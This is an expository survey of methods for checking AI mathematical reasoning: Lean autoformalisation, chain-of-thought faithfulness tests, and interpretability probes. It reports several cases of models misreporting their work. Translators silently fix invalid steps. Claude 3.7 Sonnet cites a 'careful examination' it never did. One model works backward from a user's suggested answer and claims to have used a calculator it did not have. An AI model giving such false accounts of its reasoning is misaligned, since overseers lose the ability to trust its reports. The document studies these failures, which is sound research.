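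These examples show that at least two steps of the written proof have no formal counterpart, though neither reveals a mistake in it. Finding these steps took slow comparison by hand, so there could be others. The formal proof settles whether solutions can blow up, but readers who want to learn from the written proof or grade it still have to check it in the ordinary way.

Mismatches like these are to be expected. When translating a written argument, the AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the right theorem, then stops. Nothing in this process rewards staying close to the text. If the argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to finish.

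Formal statements can also be wrong when nobody has settled them in advance. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 checked declarations. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalisation. But Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements. He could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mostly on other AI models to check whether the Lean statements matched the meaning of the originals.

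### What the impossibility result covers

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could be a perfect translator. Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients from a long list and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural-number value of p's first variable, no such n exists and r is undefined.

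They require a faithful translator to refuse in that case, so it must determine whether n exists. For k ≥ 9, no program can do this for every polynomial on a suitable list, even if it could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. More elaborate definitions make the task even harder, without limit.

Lean might not catch the mistake. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, there is a solution for every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the number the textbook defines doesn't exist. However, Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

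This worst-case result rules out a program that gives the right verdict on every possible text, but it doesn't show how often a translator will fail on the papers mathematicians actually write. The halting problem is unsolvable in the same sense, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. A translator is also allowed to answer "I can't tell". Human translators have no general method for deciding whether n exists either.

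The result also depends on what counts as faithful. A translator could write the textbook's hidden assumption into the formal statement, as "n exists, and (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", without knowing whether n exists. Lean would then accept the statement only with a proof of existence, so the false version could never pass, though some true ones might never pass either. Under this view, a translator's job is to preserve the meaning of a claim, and determining whether the claim is true is a separate task.

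Anyone who compares the two bounds for the Navier–Stokes proof can see that m + 4 differs from m + 5, so the impossibility result doesn't explain that mismatch either. A better translator, or a rule requiring the Lean proof to contain each numbered lemma as the paper states it, would remove that kind of mismatch.

### Checking a single step

Instead of formalising a whole proof, a grader can translate one step at a time. The translator lists the step's premises and its conclusion, and a second program, the prover, looks for a proof. The step "a > b and b > c, so a > c" becomes

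a, b, c : ℝ, a > b, b > c ⊢ a > c

The premises and the types of the variables come before ⊢, and the conclusion comes after it. The prover can also try to refute the statement by finding numbers that satisfy the premises but not the conclusion.

Whether a step passes can depend on which premises the translator includes. In step 3 of the rectangle solution, the model concludes that the sides are whole numbers because the perimeter and the diagonal are. If the translator uses only that reason as a premise, the prover can refute the statement with the earlier counterexample, the rectangle with sides 6 + √14 and 6 − √14. If the translator includes the whole problem, with a + b = 14 and a² + b² = 100, the conclusion is true because the sides are 6 and 8, and a good prover will find the valid derivation that the model missed. Lean then accepts the step even though the model's reason for it is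 invalid.

Translators can also repair an invalid step outright. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measure how often this happens. They divided the 1,179 ProcessBench solutions that human annotators found free of errors into 12,784 steps, each with the earlier steps it depends on. A language model then altered each step slightly to make it invalid, for instance by changing the conclusion above to c > a. Eight systems translated both versions of each step, and a prover tried to prove or refute every translation.

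Two results reveal an unfaithful translation. If the original step is valid but the prover refutes its translation, the translator has introduced an error. If the altered step is invalid but the prover proves its translation, the translator has silently corrected it. Cornish and colleagues combine these with the cases in which the translator produced no usable output:

lower bound on unfaithful translations = ½ · (share of original steps refuted) + ½ · (share of altered steps proved) + (share of all inputs with no usable output)

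Suppose a system translates 100 original steps and 100 altered ones. The prover refutes 5 of the originals and proves 30 of the altered ones, and the system produces nothing usable for 20 of the 200 inputs. The lower bound is then 0.025 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 27.5%. The true rate of failed translations may be higher, because the prover may fail to settle a bad translation and because a translation can be wrong without changing whether the statement is true. For example, a system that translated every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1 would have a bound of 0%.

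The method assumes that the altered steps are invalid. Three language models judged that 97.8% of them were invalid, and human annotators who checked a sample mostly agreed with one of those models. Leaving out the doubtful steps changed no system's result by more than one percentage point.

All four small models trained specifically for translation often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating valid steps, but it also silently corrected errors most often on the three harder problem sets. This would make sense if its training rewarded provable statements. The other four systems were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus, and they silently corrected errors much less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower overall bound than Goedel on every problem set.

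In one example, a subtle correction left the statement looking almost the same. The step began from 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed a 45 later in the step to 51. Kimina, one of the specialised models, treated x as a real number when it translated the original step, but as a natural number when it translated the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is always false and any conclusion follows from it, including one with the wrong number.

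### When a sound step fails the check

If a prover finds no proof of a step, the step may still be correct. The translator may have failed to produce anything that Lean can read. Goedel was the only specialised model that failed in this way on fewer than 10% of inputs from the harder problem sets. Mathlib may also lack a definition that the step needs, or the prover may run out of time. Some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

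Even a refutation applies only to the formal statement. Take the step "a² = 36, so a = 6", where a is the side of a rectangle. If the translator omits the premise a > 0, the prover will refute this sound step with a = −6. Choosing the wrong type can also make a true statement false. Dividing natural numbers in Lean drops the remainder, so 1/2 is 0, and ½ + ½ = 1 becomes false if the translator uses natural numbers.

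These failures matter because most steps in a typical solution are sound. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 steps are sound, and that the system proves 80% of the sound steps and 20% of the unsound ones. It leaves 190 sound steps and 40 unsound steps unproved, so only about one in six unproved steps is unsound. It also approves 10 unsound steps. A grader should therefore record "proved", "refuted" and "undecided" separately, and send the undecided steps to a person or a model judge instead of marking them wrong.

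Refutations are worth reading first because they usually come with numbers that a person can substitute into the original step. If a counterexample has a = −6, the translator clearly forgot to require that lengths be positive. But a rectangle can have sides of 6 + √14 and 6 − √14, so a counterexample with those values means the mistake is in the step.

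## Testing whether the model relied on its written steps

Traces A and D have the same lines, so a proof checker can certify every line without showing which of the two models used them. To find that out, a tester has to change the lines and see whether the answer changes too. This requires software that lets the tester edit a raw trace and have the model continue from it, which in practice means using an open-weight model or getting help from the company that runs the model.

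### Four ways to alter a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four tests that researchers still use. Lanham and colleagues illustrate them with a model that works out 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120:

| Test | Text that replaces the original trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting it short | "5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5" and nothing more | 50 |
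| Inserting an error | the same steps, but with a product of 100 | 100 |
| Rewording | the same steps, with "times" instead of × | 120 |
| Filler | rows of dots | 100 |

This imaginary model relied on its written steps. It got the wrong answer without the line that gave the product, and when that line gave a wrong product, the model used it anyway.

Cutting the trace short and inserting an error both test whether the model had settled on its answer before it finished writing. Replacing the trace with filler tests whether it helps only because a longer text allows more computation. Rewording the trace tests whether its exact phrasing encodes information that a human reader would miss.

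The experiments used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, including AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The reasoning traces averaged four sentences, which is very short by today's standards.

### Scoring the cut-short test

Lanham and colleagues cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, and had the model answer immediately at each cut. They measured how often these answers matched the one the model gave after the full trace. Du and colleagues instead let the model write new reasoning steps after the cut.

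Suppose two models produce these rates of agreement:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 92% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Model Y | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |

The reliance score is the area between the curve of agreement and the 100% line. If straight lines join the points, the average agreement in each quarter is the mean of its two ends. For Model X, these averages are 91%, 93.5%, 96% and 98.5%, so

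score = 1 − (0.91 + 0.935 + 0.96 + 0.985)/4 = 0.05

For Model Y, the figures are 15%, 35%, 65% and 90%, which gives a score of 0.49. Model X can usually give its final answer without any written steps, while Model Y needs most of its steps first.

A low average score can hide heavy reliance on a few traces. For example, Model X's answers could have depended entirely on the trace for one problem in ten and not at all for the other nine. Scores also depend on the question format. With five options, a model guessing at random still matches its later answer about 20% of the time, which lowers its score.

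| Questions | Score, cut short | Score, error inserted | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The algebra problems had the highest scores of the eight sets. The logic questions came second, although the written steps improved accuracy on them by only one percentage point. A model can therefore rely on its written steps without benefiting much from them.

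Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often the answer changed when they removed the whole trace. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, larger models relied less on their written steps, and models of any given size relied on them less for easier sums. A strong model in 2026 can probably do school arithmetic without written steps, so we learn little about it if its answers rarely change on such problems. The tester should choose problems that the model can't solve in a single pass.

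### Inserted errors and repairs

Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the trace to include a mistake, then had the original model write the rest. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The altered trace used 20% instead of 24% and reached 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

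The test reasonably counted this as a changed answer. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is, so a model that followed the altered trace and then picked the nearest option would have returned to the original answer. The test would then have counted it as ignoring the error. Questions with free-form answers avoid this problem.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran a larger study of inserted errors in *Fragile Thoughts*. They gave 13 models the first few steps of solutions to 100 grade-school problems and had the models finish each solution. Each model received the steps once as written and once with a wrong result in one equation.

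| Model | Accuracy after correct steps | Accuracy after a wrong equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Average of all 13 | 96.4% | 78.4% |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of the total. The altered solution adds 14 and 42 to get 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another problem, the altered solution gives $40 − $7 as $89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, corrected it to $33 and reached the right total. Mistral Large wrote that it would check the solution for mistakes, then used $33 without identifying the wrong line.

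Gemini 3 Flash's answer stayed the same, but it identified the wrong line, so that line affected what it wrote next. It may also have used the correct lines around it. An unchanged answer can therefore come from a model that never used the trace or from one that used it carefully enough to find the error. The text after the error helps distinguish these cases, although a silent correction like Mistral Large's makes this harder.

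A changed answer can mislead too. In a variant of the test, Aravindan and Kejriwal left the correct equation 40 + 5 = 45 in place and added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B then reinterpreted the whole problem and answered 60. The remark clearly affected its answer, but the model had not used the false result.

A tester can avoid much of this ambiguity by working out beforehand what answer the altered trace implies. If GPT-4o-mini answers 27, it almost certainly used the 54. The tester can also require an answer immediately after the error, which leaves the model little room to correct it.

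Aravindan and Kejriwal took their steps from the dataset, so their results show how models treat steps they are given, which may differ from how they treat their own. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the models' own traces, applying seven kinds of change to several open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems. The models usually recovered, especially the larger ones, but less reliably when the change came early. Expressions of doubt seemed central to recovery.

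Recovery could also make a trace more than three times as long. The change plainly affected such a trace even if its answer stayed the same, but a test that compares only answers would miss this.

### Rewording and filler

In the 2023 experiments, rewording the traces made almost no difference to accuracy, which is evidence against the model encoding hidden information in its wording. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each trace and had the original model write the rest, because the last sentences usually state the answer. The model that did the rewording was not given the question, so it couldn't add a better solution.

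Von Recum and colleagues got a different result with newer models. Rewording shortened the traces and lowered accuracy. But it also removed expressions of doubt, which could explain both effects even if the original wording contained no code. Without phrases such as "wait, is that right?" in its text, a model may be less likely to check the previous line. A better test for a code would keep those expressions and reword everything else.

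Lanham and colleagues tried filler in place of a trace, using strings of dots up to the length of the longest trace for each question. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of a trace.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses filler for a different purpose. It replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and calls the trace faithful if the answer changes and unfaithful if it doesn't. It uses only one set of dots because earlier research found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements.

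This rule is too crude to judge a single trace. If a model can solve a problem without written steps, its trace will fail the test even if it accurately describes the model's method. A trace can also pass by chance. Suppose a model ignores its traces but, because of random sampling, gives the same answer on only 80% of repeated attempts. About 20% of its traces would then count as faithful. A tester therefore also needs to rerun the unaltered traces to see how often the answer changes anyway.

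### Illogical shortcuts on Putnam problems

Arcuschin and colleagues left the traces unaltered and looked for steps that a competent solver could not have relied on. They used problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in North America, and kept the 215 out of 326 whose answers are hard to guess. Their procedure has three stages, all of which use language models as judges:

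1. Discard every response with a wrong final answer.
2. Find the critical steps, meaning those on the stated path to the answer.
3. Put eight yes-or-no questions about each step to a judge, including whether it makes an obviously invalid deduction, whether it makes the answer easier to reach, and whether the model later admits the fault.

If all eight answers fitted the pattern of an unacknowledged shortcut, one of the researchers reviewed the response by hand.

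One problem from the 2024 exam is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, correctly noted that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried a = 1 and b = 2, which make the left side 14, and noted that 14 is not a multiple of 4. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2, and gave the correct answer, n = 1.

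The model gave one failed example in place of a proof, which needs two different arguments. In both, we can assume that a, b and c have no common factor, since dividing one out leaves another solution. For n ≥ 3, the argument in MAA's *2024 Putnam Solutions* (2026) uses even numbers. The equation forces b to be even, then a, then c, so 2 is a common factor, which contradicts the assumption. For n = 2, this argument doesn't show that c is even. Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng (2024), in *Solutions to the 85th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, handle this case with remainders on division by 3. The equation makes a² + c² a multiple of 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so a and c must both be multiples of 3. Then b must be one too, which again contradicts the assumption.

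The rates below are shares of responses with right answers, after the manual review:

| Models | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 69 (18.8%) | 5 of 114 (4.4%) |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 of 81 (3.7%) | 2 of 172 (1.2%) |

Chance is unlikely to produce a difference as large as the one between the Claude versions, but it could easily produce the one between the DeepSeek models. A third pair, from Qwen, differs in the same direction, although the denominators in its published rates appear to be swapped.

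Arcuschin and colleagues present the rates as lower bounds instead of precise estimates because the sample for each model was small. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the flagged share for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 34.8% without thinking and 22.8% with thinking, apparently before any manual review. The finding that the share is lower with thinking therefore seems more reliable than any of the rates.

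Memorised answers could explain some shortcuts, so the researchers also used ten problems from the 2024 exam, which took place after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 17 of its own correct responses for shortcuts, and the manual review confirmed 14. The shortcuts therefore don't depend on having seen the problem before. The paper describes five attempts per run on ten problems but reports 91 correct responses. Five attempts at each problem would give at most 50, so it is unclear how common the shortcuts are on this exam. Even on a new problem, a model could reach a natural answer such as "only n = 1" by making an educated guess.

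### Whether the model knew that a step was illogical

Arcuschin and colleagues call these shortcuts unfaithful. They assume for the sake of argument that the trace describes how the model got its answer, and then look for a contradiction. But an illogical step does not by itself contradict that assumption, because a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately. For example, the model behind Trace B jumped from three sums to a general rule, and the trace shows that jump.

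Another of their examples shows how hard this is to judge. The task is to add up 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole-number triples (a, b, c) that are the sides of a triangle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started with all triples, and wrote that 2 + 4 + 8 + … equals 2/(1 − 2) = −2. As a statement about that sum this is absurd. Yet if a solver uses the same formula throughout and subtracts the triples that form no triangle, the result is

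−1/4 + 4/3 − 3/14 − 5/84 = 17/21

which is the correct answer, and the one the model gave. This is no coincidence. If x replaces the 2, the formulas are valid for small x, and the final expression remains valid at x = 2 because the sum over triangles converges there. The written step is false and the proof has a serious gap, but the trace may still describe what the model did.

To argue that the models knew their shortcuts were illogical, the researchers showed them their own responses in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged at least one step to be clearly illogical in all 13 of its confirmed cases, but also in 40 of its other 56 correct responses. The figures for single steps are stronger evidence, because it flagged 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcuts (81%) but only 88 of the other 1,240 steps (7%). DeepSeek R1 recognised both of its confirmed cases, while Qwen 72B recognised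 3 of 10.

So the stronger models could usually recognise the fault when asked, but this doesn't show that they knew about it while writing. In the separate conversation, the model was asked whether the step was invalid and given an example of an invalid deduction, in which someone checks a few cases and concludes that all cases are covered. A model may carry out the relevant check only after reading such a question, just as people often find mistakes in their own work when they proofread it. The model's activations, recorded as it wrote the step, would give more direct evidence of whether it knew about the fault at the time.

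Arcuschin and colleagues also reran the 13 problems twice each. Shortcuts appeared in 17 of the 26 new responses (65%), so these problems tend to produce them. They compare this rate with the original 18.8%, but the original rate covers only correct responses. The comparable new rate is 38%, or 5 of the 13 correct responses. The other 12 responses with shortcuts reached wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model already knew the answer and wrote an argument to fit it.

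The phrase "careful examination of the constraints" describes work that isn't in the response. A grader can treat the phrase as a false report without determining what happened inside the model.

### Comparing what a step needs with what affects its prediction

Most of these tests look only at the final answer. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, examine every step. First, a language model lists the earlier steps that each step logically needs, much like the dependency list for the rectangle problem. Then the researchers measure how much the model's predictions for that step change when they remove other parts of the trace:

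- D₁ is the change when they remove the earlier steps that the step doesn't need.
- D₂ is the further change when they remove the needed steps as well, leaving only the problem.

unfaithfulness = D₁/(D₁ + D₂)

A high score means that the model's predictions depend mostly on text that the stated argument does not use.

Liu and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model gives each possible token v a probability p(v) before the removal and r(v) after it, the divergence is Σ p(v) · log(p(v)/r(v)), which is 0 if nothing changes. They add up the divergence over the tokens of each step, then over all steps and the answer to score a whole trace.

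Suppose someone adds the remark "sums like this are often square numbers" to Trace A, and its last line is "The sum is 100". That line needs the number of terms and their mean, but not the remark. The table gives invented probabilities for the token "100" in two models, with all other tokens counted together:

| | All earlier steps | Needed steps only | Problem only | D₁ | D₂ | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
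| Model X | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.017 | 0.551 | 3% |
| Model Y | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.081 | 80% |

Both models are equally confident in the right answer, but Model Y gets most of its confidence from the remark.

The ratio would not detect Trace D. If a model answers 100 whatever it has written, D₁ and D₂ are both zero and the score is undefined. If the two values are tiny but not zero, the score could be anything. A tester also has to check D₁ + D₂, because a total close to zero means the model hardly used its trace.

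It is also hard to list the dependencies of an invalid step. The earlier steps don't justify the jump in Trace B, so the language model that lists the dependencies has to choose what the jump seems to depend on. Three models mostly agreed on the lists, with an overlap score of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, but they could share the same mistakes.

To test whether the score detects hidden influence, Liu and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model its own earlier answer, told it that an expert considered the answer correct, and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a set of olympiad-level problems. When they secretly supplied an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole trace rose from 17.7% to 18.9% on MATH. These changes are in the expected direction, but they are averages over many problems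 and too small to reveal a hidden hint in a single trace.

The unfaithfulness score was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. On MATH, a randomly chosen wrong response had a higher whole-trace score than a randomly chosen right one about 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if there were no relationship. For the answer-only score, the figure was about 44%, so the relationship was reversed. The results for the other models were no more consistent. A grader therefore can't use a low unfaithfulness score as evidence that the answer is correct. The comparison also doesn't show how the score relates to the soundness of the steps, because it considers only whether final answers were right.

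Uncertainty was much more clearly linked to unfaithfulness. The more uncertain a model was about the tokens of its answer, the more unfaithful that answer tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.64 on MATH and 0.80 on the olympiad-level set. Part of this link may follow from how unfaithfulness is defined, because if the needed steps already make the model nearly certain of its answer, the rest of the trace can have little further effect.

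### The consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that such tests don't measure faithfulness. The tests check whether a model's outputs for different inputs are consistent, without examining the process that produced them. A model could pass because it learned to produce matching answers and explanations through separate processes. It could also give contradictory outputs even though the same internal process produced both. When the researchers ran several such tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which would be strange if the tests all measured the same property.

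Their more specific objection to the inserted-error test is that it assumes the model needs its trace. If the model can solve the problem from the question alone, its answer may stay the same simply because it worked from the question. That wouldn't show that the model would ignore a trace it needed.

Arcuschin and colleagues largely accept the general point. In a separate experiment, they asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the Salar is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200. In the sample traces, the model compared hemispheres to answer the first question, but for the second it argued that such a comparison is meaningless between continents. At least one of these arguments can't fully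 explain its answers. But the researchers can't rule out that the order of the names affected which facts the model recalled. They call what they measure "behavioural faithfulness", which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the internal computation.

The objection is weaker against tests that alter the trace, because the trace is part of the input from which the model computes its answer. If changing 56 to 54 in the trace reliably changes the answer from 28 to 27, the written number affected the model's computation, so the test shows more than whether the model's outputs agree. This is enough to establish that the model relied on the written step, and it helps a grader predict what the model will do after a similar mistake.

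This test doesn't establish that the model uses the text with the meaning a reader would give it. *State over Tokens* describes a program that writes every intermediate number 10 too high, then subtracts the 10 again in its calculations between written lines. The program would pass the test because changing any of its written numbers changes its answer. Only examining those calculations would reveal the subtraction.

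## Looking inside the model while it calculates

Some of a model's work may never appear in its text, like the hidden subtraction in the program that writes every number 10 too high. To produce each token, a language model computes intermediate numbers called activations. At each layer, it has a list of activations for every token so far. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 entries. Researchers who have the model can record these numbers, look for patterns in them, and change them while the model runs.

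Looking inside the model could distinguish Trace A from Trace D, because the two models write the same words but calculate differently. It can also show where a written number came from, whereas altering the number in the text only shows how the model uses it afterwards.

### Adding 36 and 59

A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually plays a part in many unrelated calculations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, by building a stand-in for parts of it out of 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few kinds of text, so a person can often give it a meaning, such as "the sum ends in 5". An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others and, through them, the next token. The researchers remove the graph's weak connections and group similar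 features by hand. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

For the input "36+59=", the graph has two main paths:

- On the rough path, features for adding something near 57 lead to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to "the sum is near 92".
- On the last-digit path, features for a number that ends in 9 lead to one for adding a 6 and a 9 in the last place, and then to "the sum ends in 5".

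The rough path gives 92, which is off by 3, and the last-digit path gives only the final digit, 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This schoolbook method is a sound and complete argument, but it isn't faithful, because the graph for this conversation had the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

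The model wrote this explanation after its answer, so the answer could not have depended on it. The case is therefore weak evidence about steps that a model writes before answering.

A graph describes the stand-in, so its paths are only hypotheses about the real model until someone tests them there. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in some unexpected places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature controls the year's last digit, at least in that citation.

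### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the other case, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

The graph shows the model combining the suggested 4 with the 5 it was about to multiply by. Since 4/5 = 0.8, it wrote a cosine beginning with 0.8, and multiplying that by 5 led to the user's answer. With the angle in radians, the correct cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78.

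This trace is neither sound nor faithful. Nothing in the problem supports 0.8, and the trace presents the answer as following from the cosine when the model actually worked backward from the answer to get the cosine. It is like a Trace C written to fit a known answer. Changing the 0.8 in the text might still show that the model used it in the next line, but it would not show where the 0.8 came from.

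Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, and each time the model's output moved away from 0.8. They also varied the answer suggested by the user. On the cosine problem, the traces kept ending at the suggested number. On the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, the traces found that the root of 64 is 8 regardless of the suggestion. This second test only requires changing the question, so anyone can run it.

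Without a suggested answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the method could have missed one. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases are successes. The stand-in also doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and the graphs include the differences as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The graphs don't trace why the model attends to one part of the text rather than another, so they can't explain why it used the suggested answer at all. A graph that shows no backward reasoning is therefore only slight evidence that there was none.

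### Comparing the graphs of right and wrong steps

People interpreted those graphs one at a time. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* describes an automatic method, circuit-based reasoning verification. The researchers built an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly they influenced the output, how densely they were connected and how uncertain the model was about the next token. They then trained a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones using only these numbers.

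The steps came from generated true-or-false expressions, generated arithmetic, and grade-school word problems. A program labelled the first two sets, and a larger Llama model labelled the third. People reviewed a substantial part of the model's labels.

The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing scores 50%.

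| Classifier trained on | Tested on true-or-false | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on grade school |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Grade school | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best method without graphs | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, and using them beats other methods by a large margin on arithmetic. The model's uncertainty explains little of that margin, since the arithmetic score fell only to 89.6% without the group of numbers that includes uncertainty.

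But a classifier trained on one kind of problem was often useless on another, so the researchers did not find a general sign of bad reasoning. Even on familiar kinds of problems, catching 95% of the wrong steps meant also flagging 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in the grade-school problems. The researchers consider that the method requires too much computation for routine checking.

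They also used a graph to correct a mistake. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model found 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98 and finally 105. The graph for the faulty step included an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature.

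These results show that the features affect what the model writes, but they don't quite show why it made the mistake. The multiplication feature was in the last layer, just before the output, so setting it to zero may only have stopped the model from writing a multiplication. Whatever led it to multiply could be in earlier layers. Two selected examples also can't show how often such a repair works.

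### Predicting the answer before the trace ends

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, and it is much cheaper than a graph. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses one of the simplest kinds on yes-or-no questions. The researchers record the activations x at the last token before the trace begins. They average them over the questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", and again over those it answers "no", and take the difference:

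w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, a high cosine between x and w predicts a "yes". If the predictions are accurate, the activations indicate the answer before the model has written any working. The model may be recalling or guessing the answer, as it may have done in solutions with miracle steps.

On problems that need several steps, the answer seems to appear much later. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-32B and a smaller model for twelve tasks. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe for Qwen3-32B gave the right answer a 51% probability just before the model counted the last digit in its trace, and 94% just after. This suggests the model needed its written count. In almost all the tasks, the early signals predicted the right answer less often than the model gave it when told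 to answer without a trace, so they were probably rough impressions and not finished solutions.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They cut the reasoning short, as Lanham and colleagues did, but recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in its answer after each sentence. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. If confidence starts at 5% and goes to 8%, 12%, 91% and 93% after successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence.

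They tested three open models with 14 to 26 billion parameters on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. In gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled abruptly. That model reached the boundary after 43% to 68% of its tokens, depending on the problem set, and Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23%. The text after the boundary often contained doubt and rechecking, but the answer hardly ever changed. A reader could easily mistake those passages for the part that decided the answer.

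To see which side of the boundary mattered, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on the 2025 AIME:

| Numbers altered | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two columns aren't quite comparable, because when the researchers made changes before the boundary, they also removed the rest of the trace, so the model couldn't use later text to recover. Making half of the later numbers wrong changed 28% of the answers, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the later steps have little to no influence. The study also excluded problems that the model could solve without a trace, so the percentages don't describe traces in general.

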